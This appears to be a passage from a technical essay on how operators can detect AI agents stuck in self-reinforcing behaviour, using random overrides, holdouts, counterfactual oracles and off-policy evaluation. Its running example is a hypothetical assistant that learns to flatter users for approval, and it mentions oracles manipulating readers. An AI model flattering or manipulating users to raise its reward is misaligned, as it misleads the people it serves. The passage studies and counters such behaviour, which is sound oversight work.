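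By contrast, an agent that got stuck through early bad luck keeps a separate estimate for each action. If it learns from the overridden conversations, it will switch by itself, because an average of 55% from five old trials rises to about 79% after 134 new answers with 80% approval are added. Esponda and Pouzo state more generally that if an agent's model includes the truth and its data reveal what every action leads to, its equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which it does what is actually best. Random overrides provide the missing data, but they can't correct a model that excludes the truth.

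Operators can use the difference to diagnose the problem. If the overrides show that honesty wins more approval, and the agent has had the same data without changing, the fault is in its model or how it learns. More experience of the same kind is then unlikely to fix it.

### Policies that keep every option open

Operators may prefer to build the randomness into the system permanently. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The lender accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above a cut-off, adds the results to its data, refits its model and repeats. Defaults reveal a first cut-off that is too low, but if it is too high, the lender turns away people who would have repaid and collects no repayment data on them.

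Kilbertus and colleagues prove two results about such fixed cut-offs. First, when the initial rule refuses a group that would have been worth lending to, some rule that still refuses them does as well as any other on the collected data. This is the argument from two worlds with the same log, applied to loans. The second result concerns repeated refitting with learning methods that change their decisions only when they make errors on the data they have, as many do. If a lender uses such a method and makes no errors on the people it accepted, it keeps refusing everyone it used to refuse, so a rule that starts out too strict never becomes the best one.

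Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the problem by using American credit scores to simulate applicants to a hypothetical bank that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. For each starting cut-off between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores, fitted a standard model to the simulated repayments above the cut-off, and used it to set a new lending rule. With starting cut-offs of 650 or more, the new rules were practically useless, and more data would not have helped. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules. These results depend on how badly that model extrapolates to lower scores, and they accept that a method that properly measured the uncertainty in its predictions might avoid the problem.

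Their remedy is an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. They prove that data from any such policy are enough, in principle, to find the best policy, after weighting each case by one over its propensity (its chance of a loan). That chance can be small, although small propensities produce large weights and therefore noisy estimates. Lending to every hundredth rejected applicant would also work, so randomness isn't strictly necessary. For a learning agent, though, a fixed schedule is riskier than a random draw, because the agent might learn to recognise the cases it will not decide.

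A company could instead explore where it is most uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 job applications to a large American firm. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and only 10% of the interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues built two screening programs. The first picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data:

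```
score  =  predicted chance of being hired  +  1.96 × uncertainty
```

Both programs started from the firm's records for 2016 and 2017, then screened the applicants from 2018 and early 2019, updating after every hundred applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Program that picks the best predictions | 4.2% | 32% |
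| Program that also explores | 24.3% | 27% |

The recruiters were evidently passing over people whom the firm would have hired. The program without exploration also found many of these people, because the recruiters' choices had been varied enough to learn from. But it cut interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, so it would have collected even less evidence about whether its low estimates for them were right. The exploring program gathered more information, but its hiring rate was five points lower. Li and colleagues expect exploration to be most useful when there is little early data or when the link between résumés and success changes over time. When they simulated such changes in an extension of the study, the exploring program learned about them more effectively.

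These hiring rates are estimates, because neither program actually chose whom to interview. Li and colleagues could see outcomes only for people whom the recruiters had interviewed. If the program selected fifty theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed only five, the program learned from those five. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates by reweighting the results of similar applicants, which is reasonable here because recruiters saw little beyond the information in the data. They also used an unintended experiment: the firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were far more lenient than others. Among applicants whose interview depended on which recruiter they got, those the exploring program rated highly were more likely to be hired. Operators should look for accidental randomization like this before they intervene in a system, though this method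 can't test applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

An exploration bonus has a weakness that random overrides don't, because the agent calculates it from its own model. In the one-parameter example, each flattering answer makes the assistant more certain about θ. Since θ also determines the approval rate it expects for honesty, it becomes more certain about that rate without ever trying honesty, and its bonus for honesty would shrink to zero. Thompson sampling can lose its exploration in the same way. An operator who suspects the agent's model is wrong should therefore schedule exploration independently of it.

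### Randomising how much influence a prediction has

Operators sometimes want to know whether an agent's output affects the data it will later learn from. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are "newsy", partly from how often people click on them. The engine displays the results it predicts are newsy more prominently, so people click on them more, which raises the predictions.

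Today's and tomorrow's predictions will resemble each other even if there is no such loop, so a correlation between them proves nothing. Wager and colleagues add a small random number ν to each prediction before the system uses it. Since ν comes from a random number generator, it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only if today's output changed something in the world. In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β units, and the estimate of β is

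```
β̂   =  Cov( tomorrow's prediction, ν ) / Var( ν )

SE   ≈  ( spread of tomorrow's prediction ) / ( spread of ν × √n )
```

Here, n is the number of predictions and "spread" means standard deviation. Suppose tomorrow's predictions have a spread of 1, the noise has a spread of 0.1, and β is 0.1. Detecting this loop with 80% power takes (2.80 / 0.01)², or about 78,000 predictions. Tomorrow's prediction can usually be estimated well from today's, so Wager and colleagues first subtract the predictable part. If that halves the spread, about 20,000 predictions are enough. They also extend the method to nonlinear feedback by fitting a flexible curve for how tomorrow's prediction responds to today's.

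Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine, but the feedback was artificial. They fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 historical records, then simulated feedback in the rest using half a dozen rules that raised certain features after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules didn't quite fit its assumptions. The results are encouraging for the statistical method, but they don't show what it would find in a live system.

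Small noise is useful because users will hardly notice it and it can detect loops that nobody thought of. But it only shows what happens close to the current output. It can't turn agreement into a correction the way it can slightly raise a newsiness score, which leaves the prediction much the same. Finding a loop also doesn't prove that the equilibrium is bad, since a prediction can influence the world and still lead to the best available result.

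Wager and colleagues would ideally have switched the predictor off now and then, but they worried that other software depended on it. The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, does something very close to this. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everybody, waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score at all:

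```
reward  =  −( outcome − answer )²    if nobody sees the answer
reward  =  0                         if people see it
```

The oracle is scored only on how well it predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so an answer can't raise the score by making itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it to stop a very capable AI from manipulating its readers, but their small experiment is about self-confirming forecasts. A neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8.

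A forecaster that learned from published cases would keep raising its forecast until it reached 10.5, where the forecast comes true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its record would then be perfect, and the log would not show that the company would have earned 6 without a published forecast. The counterfactual oracle, trained only on hidden answers, correctly learned 6. Its published forecasts were wrong because publishing them still changed profits.

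*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws such designs as networks of causes. It attributes the effect to a missing link from the real world, in which people read the answer, to the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system plans with. Users no longer miss out on answers, but the variant doesn't produce the real outcomes, free of the agent's influence, that make the original design useful for detection.

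The design suits questions with outcomes that a program can check, such as next quarter's profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that to learn whether a treatment works, someone must test it in the cases where the answer stays hidden. For recommendations, they suggest funding both the research project the AI picks and one drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. An operator can use the same comparison to check whether an agent's favourite action does better than a random one.

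### Randomisation with language models

A router, the software that decides which language model should answer each request, faces the same problem as the lender. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), the router sees only how well the chosen model did, so if it settles early on one model, it stops learning about the others. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router for commercial use and compares ways to prevent this. One version picks a model at random in a fixed share of requests. Another tries every model a minimum number of times before it starts to choose. The permanent random share is better for detecting a stuck router, because it would eventually reveal a model that improves six months later. Compulsory trials at the start reduce the danger of early bad luck but can't detect that later improvement.

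Studies of health advice have gone further and randomly assigned the whole method of choosing a message. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), each participant received a daily message encouraging exercise for 30 days. A random draw each day decided which of five systems would produce the participant's message, so the researchers could compare systems within the same person. The systems were a random baseline, a learning algorithm, two versions of a language model, and a combination of the algorithm with a language model. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) used a similar set. Its baseline picked one of four persuasion techniques at random and sent a fixed text written by psychologists, while the language models chose a technique and also personalised the wording. A difference in results between the baseline and the language models could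 therefore come from the choice of technique or from the wording. An operator who wants to test one choice has to keep everything else about the answer the same.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that asking a language-model agent to explore for itself, though simpler than assigning actions at random, may not work well. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on simple choice problems. When the models had ten actions available and wrote no reasoning before each choice, they tried only about a quarter of the actions and added hardly any after the first ten steps. They also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their context, even when it had earned little. With a 5% holdout, flattery would still be by far the most frequent action in the context, so an agent with this tendency might keep flattering even if it could represent both approval rates.

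Instructions to explore help to some extent. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often committed early to a poor option unless the prompt told them to explore, and even then they had trouble when the options differed only slightly. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that models could pick the best action from past results in small problems but did worse as the problems grew. That is another reason to use ordinary statistics, rather than a language model, to compare the averages.

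Training can make the danger harder to see. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on such problems and measured how often, from a given point in a 300-round game, they never chose the best action again. The trained models did better on average than the untrained one but abandoned the best action for good more often, so an operator who watched only average performance would have approved the training. All of these tests used small artificial games and outdated models, so current agents may well explore better. Random overrides work either way, because they don't rely on the agent to explore.

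### What random overrides cost and what they miss

A few unwelcome corrections do little harm, but random actions can be unacceptable where a single bad one is serious. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that randomising bail decisions completely would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. An assistant that advises on drug doses shouldn't recommend a random one. Operators in such fields can choose randomly from a set of actions that experts consider safe, or randomise only in one direction. A lender, for example, can keep accepting everyone it trusts and give loans to a random few of those it would refuse. A test restricted to a vetted set gives no evidence about actions outside it.

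Another way to limit harm is to override the agent only when it rates two actions about equally, so the expected loss is close to zero by its own estimate. This is useful for improving an agent whose estimates are roughly right, but of little use for finding out whether they are. The flattering assistant expects honesty to do much worse than flattery, so this rule would not override it in the conversations where that estimate is wrong.

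Rare situations take a long time to test. If only one conversation in a hundred concerns a business plan, collecting 134 honest answers about business plans takes about 270,000 conversations at a 5% holdout. Operators can hold out a larger share of conversations on rare topics, as long as they log the new propensity. Testing more topics also produces more false alarms. If operators test twenty topics at the 5% level and none has a real difference, they will get one false alarm on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a stricter threshold for each topic, which raises the number of honest answers needed per topic from 134 to about 256.

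The result also applies only to the alternative that users received. If the randomly assigned answers are blunt corrections and 60% of users approve, honesty seems less popular than flattery, even though 80% might have approved of a gentle correction. More conversations will only make the estimate for blunt corrections more precise. Operators can test several versions, but someone has to think of each one, and each needs its own sample of answers.

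Some improvements appear only when several actions change together. For example, a coding assistant might neither write tests nor run them. Either step alone would achieve nothing, but doing both could raise the share of working programs by ten percentage points. If operators override each step independently 5% of the time, both changes occur together in one task out of 400. Averaged over all the tasks where the assistant had to write tests, the benefit is half a percentage point, which would take more than a million tasks to detect. Assigning the two steps together as a single alternative reduces that to a few thousand tasks.

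Corrections can work in a similar way. A user might welcome honesty from the first message but be confused by one honest answer in the middle of a flattering conversation, so the natural unit to randomise is the conversation rather than the single answer. Even a conversation is too small a unit if the effect of honesty takes months to build up or spreads from one user to another.

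## When must whole users, groups or periods be held out?

Randomly overriding single answers can mislead operators if users have already adapted to the agent. In the earlier example, months of flattery cut approval of a correction from 80% to 40%, while flattery gets 70%. Overriding 5% of answers at that point would show honesty trailing flattery by 30 points. It would show the same gap a year later, because the other 95% of answers would keep users accustomed to agreement.

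To find out what honesty would achieve once users expect it, operators have to give the same users honest answers every time and wait. If approval recovers along an exponential curve with a time constant of four weeks (an illustrative figure), then

```
approval of honesty after t weeks  =  80%  −  40% × e^(−t/4)
```

Honesty overtakes flattery after about five and a half weeks and reaches 78% by week twelve. A two-week test would average only 49%. The average over all twelve weeks is still only 67%, so an operator who pooled the whole record would choose flattery, even though honesty had been ahead for more than six weeks. It is safer to plot the weekly results and judge by the level at which they flatten out.

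### Long tests that changed the answer

Google's search advertising group had to measure slow changes of this kind. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general ("ads blindness"), while good ads make people more willing to click. An ordinary A/B test compares two randomly chosen groups that are given different versions. Running one for months didn't isolate the learning, because seasons and other changes to the system altered the direct effect of the ads by more than the size of the learning effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design.

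The experimenters added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same ads. Any difference that remained must have come from what people saw earlier. To avoid waiting months for that result, they also showed the new ads to a separate group, drawn afresh each day from people who otherwise saw the old ads. Each day, this one-day group and the group that had seen the new ads throughout saw the same ads and differed only in their histories. With the assistant in week twelve, honest answers would get 78% approval from users who had received them throughout and 40% from one-day users. The 38-point gap measures how far users' expectations have shifted.

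The studies usually lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. The effects on smartphones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They concede that a short test might have supported showing more ads. Their summary gives no revenue figures or sample sizes. Their groups also consisted of browser cookies, and cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual users. In response, they cite negative controls and their finding that ad quality predicted the learning effects, which a bias in the cookies would not explain.

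In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024) randomly divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups and kept each listener in the same group for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listening was three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested. The shorter test would have had the direction right, but a threefold error can still reverse a decision. For example, if extra ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 10% and listening falls by 5%, total revenue rises by about 4.5%. If listening eventually falls by 15%, total revenue drops by 6.5%.

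### When one group's treatment affects the other's results

A long test on fixed groups still assumes that neither group's treatment affects the other's results. Statisticians call it interference when the outcome for one unit, such as a user, depends on the treatment other units receive. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, repeats a classic example in which rain carries fertiliser from one experimental plot to the next. He argues that competing models interfere in a similar way whenever they learn from a shared pool of data, even if their users never meet.

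Suppose two assistants keep a separate approval estimate for each action, and both start out wrongly rating flattery above honesty. One explores, choosing the action it rates lower 5% of the time, and the other is greedy. If each learns only from its own users, the exploring assistant soon learns that honesty gets 80% approval. It then averages 79.5%, because it still flatters 5% of the time, while the greedy one stays at 70%. If they share data, the greedy assistant learns about honesty from the exploring assistant's users. It is then always honest and gets 80%, half a point more than the exploring assistant. The operators would launch the greedy assistant and lose their only source of data about alternatives.

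Jeunen's simulation shows the same reversal. Five learning methods each chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%, over two million rounds, and he repeated the run 20 times. When the methods shared data, those that did little exploring performed very well. When each learned only from its own choices, Thompson sampling, which had looked poor, clearly came first, and a method that picked an item at random 5% of the time rose from last place to second. Jeunen says that real systems have far more items and far less data on each, so the simulation shows that the ranking can reverse but not how often it does. Separating the data also slows learning, because each version has fewer examples to learn from.

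Operators who keep some users on an honest assistant should keep those users' responses out of the main agent's training data until the comparison is over. Otherwise, the main agent may also learn to be honest, and the two groups will look alike. Separate training data may not be enough if both agents share descriptions of users or items that keep updating during the test. Freezing both agents removes this interference, but then the test can't show what either would learn.

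Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a wider problem at the games platform Roblox. A new model on trial usually serves a small share of users, ρ, while the old model continues to shape what everyone else sees, what creators make and what data both models train on. They define the resulting bias as

```
Bias(ρ)  =  effect measured when a share ρ of users has the new model
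            −  effect of moving everybody from the old model to the new one
```

When ρ is small, they expect the bias to be negative, so a good new model looks worse than it is. A game that needs many simultaneous players may fail in a 5% trial because too few people see it. Creators have little reason to adapt their work to a model that hardly anyone uses. This bias is a problem when testing an agent suspected of being stuck, because it favours the agent's existing behaviour.

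Zheng and Zhao's evidence consists of two examples. Roblox introduced a new format for thumbnail images in two phases, to different segments of users. Both times, the test before launch found no significant effect, but the analysis afterwards found an improvement. Changes to the ranking algorithm also showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes, and other factors, such as a change in season, could explain a difference over time. The larger gains after launch are still notable, because gains normally shrink after launch. Companies tend to launch the versions that did best in testing, and those versions did best partly through luck.

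Zheng and Zhao suggest training each model only on data from its own group, with equal traffic, although they warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to increase the new model's share of traffic in stages, including one at 50%, and see whether its advantage grows. If it is 0.2 points ahead at 5% and 2 points ahead at 50%, linear extrapolation gives 4 points at full deployment, but the relationship may not be linear, particularly if a game needs a minimum number of players. Zheng and Zhao also recommend checking after launch which content gained viewers and whether those viewers were satisfied.

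### Choosing what to randomise

Operators should randomise units large enough to contain the effect they are looking for. Habits and expectations mostly belong to individual users, so a user is the natural unit for the flattering assistant. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook and similar companies already keep a standing group of users who receive none of the changes under test, to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. Such a group could show that an agent has become worse than its starting version, but not that it is stuck at something worse than an alternative nobody has tried.

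Individual users are too small a unit if they influence each other. Colleagues may compare the assistant's answers, in which case operators can hold out whole companies. On a platform with creators, a group has to include both creators and their audience, perhaps everyone who uses a particular language. Large groups make the test less precise because responses within a group resemble each other. If single, independent answers would require a sample of n, and each user or group supplies m answers with a correlation of r between them, the requirement becomes

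```
answers needed  =  n × [ 1 + (m − 1) × r ]
```

Detecting a ten-point gap took 134 independent honest answers. If each user gives 20 responses with a correlation of 0.2, it takes about 640, from 32 users. If each company gives 2,000 responses with a correlation of only 0.05, it takes about 13,500, from seven companies. Seven companies are too few for random assignment to reliably make the two sides comparable.

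Some systems can't be divided into groups. A delivery company's pricing program, for example, may serve one city, where cheap orders for some customers use up couriers that others need. Operators can then run a switch-back, in which the whole system switches between two versions over randomly chosen periods. This captures effects that pass through the shared couriers if they fade quickly after each switch, but it works badly when users adapt slowly. If the assistant alternates weekly between honesty and flattery, and users' expectations rise and fall with the four-week time constant used above, approval of honesty stays near 60%. Honesty then seems ten points worse than flattery, although it would be ten points better once users had adapted. Switching every quarter gives users time to adapt but provides only four periods a year.

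| Unit randomised | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Immediate response to an alternative action | Changes in habits and expectations |
| Users | Adaptation by each user over months | Influence between users, or between users and creators |
| Groups | Adaptation and influence inside each group | Small effects, because there are few groups; influence between groups |
| Periods (switch-back) | Fast effects that run through the whole system | Slow adaptation and anything that carries over from one period to the next |

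None of these designs prevents interference through a shared learner, which requires separate training data or frozen models whatever the unit.

### How many people to hold out when it may harm them

Withholding a medical tool for years may cost a great deal. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how many people to hold out in such cases. They study risk scores that help doctors decide whom to treat. Treatment prevents some of the illness that the score predicted, so a new score fitted to the treated patients would underestimate their risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore propose leaving a random set of patients without a score and fitting the next score to them. The total cost is

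```
ℓ(n)  =  k₁ · n  +  k₂(n) · (N − n)
```

N is the number of people and n the number held out. k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score fitted to n people. More data make the score better, with diminishing returns, so k₂(n) falls steeply at first and then levels off. The cost is lowest where

```
k₁ − k₂(n)  =  −k₂′(n) · (N − n)
```

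The left side is the harm from holding out one more person, and the right side is the benefit to everyone else from the slightly better score that this person's data allow. If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the optimum is n = √( aN / (k₁ − c) ). If the population is 100 times larger, the optimal holdout is then only ten times larger, so the share of people held out is a tenth as large.

Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, which makes N about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. One method puts the best holdout size at 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. Another gives 13,313 women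 and 8,164 cases. The expected number of cases evidently changes little near the optimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because expected harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small. The original patient data were not public, so they used synthetic records to estimate how the score improves with more data.

Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the women held out. They defend this by arguing that every alternative makes the score less accurate for the whole population. Under assumptions that include continual change in the true risks, they prove that costs grow in proportion to N^(2/3) with suitable holdouts and sufficiently frequent updates, but at least in proportion to N if the old score is kept or is refitted to treated patients. This argument is about total costs, and it offers little to a woman who would have received aspirin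 outside the holdout. They accept that if no one may go without a score, k₁ is effectively infinite and doctors must accept a worse score.

Operators checking for a stuck agent can use the same cost function, with k₂(n) as the average cost of whichever behaviour they choose after testing n people. They don't know beforehand which group will be worse off. If the agent is stuck, the users in the holdout may be better off than the rest.

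### People who leave, cross over or refuse

A long holdout loses people, and those who leave usually differ from those who stay. Suppose that 70% of users would approve of honest answers 80% of the time, and the other 30% would approve only 20% of the time. The overall approval rate is 62%, below the 70% for flattery. If the second group stops using the assistant, approval among the remaining users rises to 80%, and honest answers seem to get more approval than flattery. Operators must therefore track everyone they originally assigned and count leaving as an outcome. Huang and colleagues did this by measuring whether people still listened to Pandora at all in the final month.

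Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed news publishers' results for 1% of users in eight EU countries for two and a half months. Google's revenue from search ads didn't change, but the number of daily users fell by 0.8%. The effect at Pandora grew considerably after the first month, so a longer test at Google might have found a larger loss. Companies can assign users to a reduced service like this without asking them, which avoids refusals at the outset but doesn't show whether those users would have consented.

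People may also get the treatment meant for the other group. A held-out user with a second account can go back to the flattering assistant, and a doctor who has learned how a risk score works can apply the same reasoning to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to patients in the holdout. If a fifth of held-out users' answers come from the usual assistant, a ten-point gap shrinks to eight, and detecting it takes about 56% more answers.

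When participants can refuse, the result may depend on who agrees to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem while studying whether AI tools speed up programmers. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers from the first study and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

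METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, though lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of their assigned no-AI tasks. AI probably helps most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tested how much this could matter by assigning deliberately high speedups to the missing developers and tasks, which raised the overall estimate from about 6% to 20%.

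The same thing could happen to an operator who asks for volunteers to try a more honest assistant. The users most attached to flattery would be the least likely to volunteer, so the test would make honesty look more popular than it is. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would reduce the number of withheld tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People are more likely to accept a short restriction, but a short experiment can't show effects that take months to develop.

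## Can logged data show that another policy would have done better?

A new experiment takes time, and people may refuse to take part, so operators will first want to know what they can learn from their existing logs. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The method weights the outcome of each logged action by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would correct users half the time and the old one did so a tenth of the time, the outcome of each logged correction counts five times.

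### Four estimators and what they assume

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out three of the four standard estimators below, and *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) gives the self-normalised one:

```
weight                w_i  =  π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)

inverse propensity    (1/n) Σ_i  w_i · r_i
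self-normalised       Σ_i  w_i · r_i  /  Σ_i  w_i
direct model          (1/n) Σ_i  m(x_i, new)
doubly robust         (1/n) Σ_i  [ m(x_i, new)  +  w_i · ( r_i − m(x_i, a_i) ) ]
```

Here, x_i is the situation in conversation i, a_i is the action the agent took, and r_i is the outcome. π_old(a|x) is the propensity, the old policy's chance of taking action a in situation x. m(x, a) is a model's prediction of the outcome, and m(x, new) is that prediction averaged over the actions the new policy would take.

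The inverse-propensity estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and there is overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The self-normalised estimate needs the same conditions and is usually less noisy, but it has a small bias in small samples. A direct model needs no propensities, but it has to be right about the actions the new policy would take. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the model's weighted errors on the log. Given overlap, it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues require the model to be fixed before it is tested, for example by fitting it to a part of the log that the test doesn't use. All four estimators also assume that an action's chance of success in a given situation does not change over time.

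In the log from the 5% holdout, users approve of flattery 70% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. Operators can expect 134 honest answers in 2,680 conversations. To estimate how a policy of always being honest would do, they use the agent's own model, which has a single parameter for both approval rates.

| Estimator | Average estimate for honesty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 80% | 7.6 points |
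| Self-normalised | 80% | 3.5 points |
| Direct, with the agent's model | 32.5% | 0.9 points |
| Doubly robust, with the agent's model | 80% | 5.3 points |

The inverse-propensity estimate is noisy mainly because the number of honest answers varies by chance, which accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. Each approved honest answer counts as 20 approvals (one over 5%), and the estimator divides the total by 2,680 however many honest answers there are. If the random draw produces 150 honest answers and 80% of those users approve, the estimate is 120 × 20 / 2,680, or about 90%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead, so here it gives the approval rate among the honest answers, 120/150, or 80%.

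The direct estimate has the smallest standard error but is wrong by almost 50 points. An operator who chose an estimator by its precision would pick the direct estimate and conclude that the agent was right to flatter. The doubly robust estimate uses the same bad model but corrects for the error in it because the propensities are correct.

Operators therefore need only an average to evaluate a single fixed action. Reweighting becomes useful when the new policy's action depends on the situation. If a log includes overrides on twenty topics, operators can use it to evaluate every policy that picks honesty or flattery separately for each topic, which is more than a million policies. Luck will account for part of the best policy's score, so operators should check that policy on fresh conversations.

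They should also check that the average weight is close to one, as it should be if the logged propensities are right. Suppose a software fault makes the assistant honest 10% of the time while the log records 5%. The average weight is then about 2, and the inverse-propensity estimate is an impossible 160%. The self-normalised estimate is still 80%, which is correct here but does not reveal the fault. Very large weights are another warning sign. In the advertising data of *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, the weights for banners with four or more slots were so large relative to the sample that the usual confidence intervals were probably invalid.

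### When the log has no examples

If the assistant was never honest, every weight for the honest policy is zero. The inverse-propensity estimate is therefore zero, and the self-normalised estimate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The doubly robust estimator returns the model's prediction uncorrected, because the log has no honest answers from which to measure the model's errors. If that model is the agent's own, fitted only to flattering answers, the estimate is 30%, which is the belief the operators wanted to check. A new model's prediction would also be a guess if it were fitted to the same log.

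The answer in this case is a range. Partial identification means reporting every value consistent with both the data and a stated set of assumptions. If the only assumption is that approval lies between 0% and 100%, honesty's approval rate could be anything in that range wherever data are missing. The range for a whole policy can still be narrow if only a few situations lack data. Suppose the holdout covered everything except business plans, which make up 10% of conversations, and 80% of users approved of honesty elsewhere. Ignoring sampling error, approval under a policy of always being honest is then at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% and at most 72% + 10% = 82%. Even the lower bound exceeds the 70% for flattery, although honesty might do very badly on business plans.

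Statisticians call these Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow them by assuming smoothness, so that similar situations have similar average outcomes. If d measures the distance between two situations, the average outcome may change by at most L per unit of distance. In a situation where the agent never tried the action, this gives

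```
lower limit at x  =  max over tried x′ of  [ m(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ]
upper limit at x  =  min over tried x′ of  [ m(x′) + L · d(x, x′) ]
```

where m(x′) is the estimated average outcome in a situation x′ where the agent did try it. Suppose operators can score how much a user has riding on a claim from 0 to 1. The assistant has corrected users only at scores up to 0.5, where 78% approved throughout. If L is 0.4, approval of a correction at a score of 0.7 must lie between 70% and 86%, and at 1.0 between 58% and 98%. The log then favours honesty over flattery, at 70%, only up to a score of 0.7.

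Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. They kept only data that could have come from a more cautious policy that never showed the less promising articles to users unlikely to click, and used these data to evaluate policies that showed such articles to more people. Between 4% and 17% of the visits had no overlap. A direct model overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the Manski bounds, and for larger values of L they consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the full random data. The policies differed on a modest share of visits, which is a much easier case than evaluating an action nobody has tried anywhere.

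The result depends heavily on L, and the data can only show that a value is too small. In another of their tests, L = 2 was compatible with the fitted model in nearly every sample of 5,000 cases, but in only about a tenth of samples of 10,000. Outcomes may also change faster where the agent has no experience. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value, and suggest working out how smooth the outcome would have to be for the decision to hold, then asking experts whether that is plausible. In the Yahoo data, an operator who required a click rate of at least 4.5% could adopt one of the policies if L was no more than 0.5. The bounds are of little use when situations have hundreds of features, because almost every case is then far from every other.

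### Sequences of decisions

Many agents act repeatedly before anyone sees a result. The weight of a logged sequence is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can quickly shrink to nothing. Suppose the new policy always picks one action at each step, and the old policy picked that action half the time. After ten steps, only about one logged sequence in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step. If operators override single answers with honest ones 5% of the time, a conversation with ten honest answers turns up about once in ten trillion conversations. If they override whole conversations at the same rate, it turns up once in twenty.

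A useful warning is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative as the weighted ones:

```
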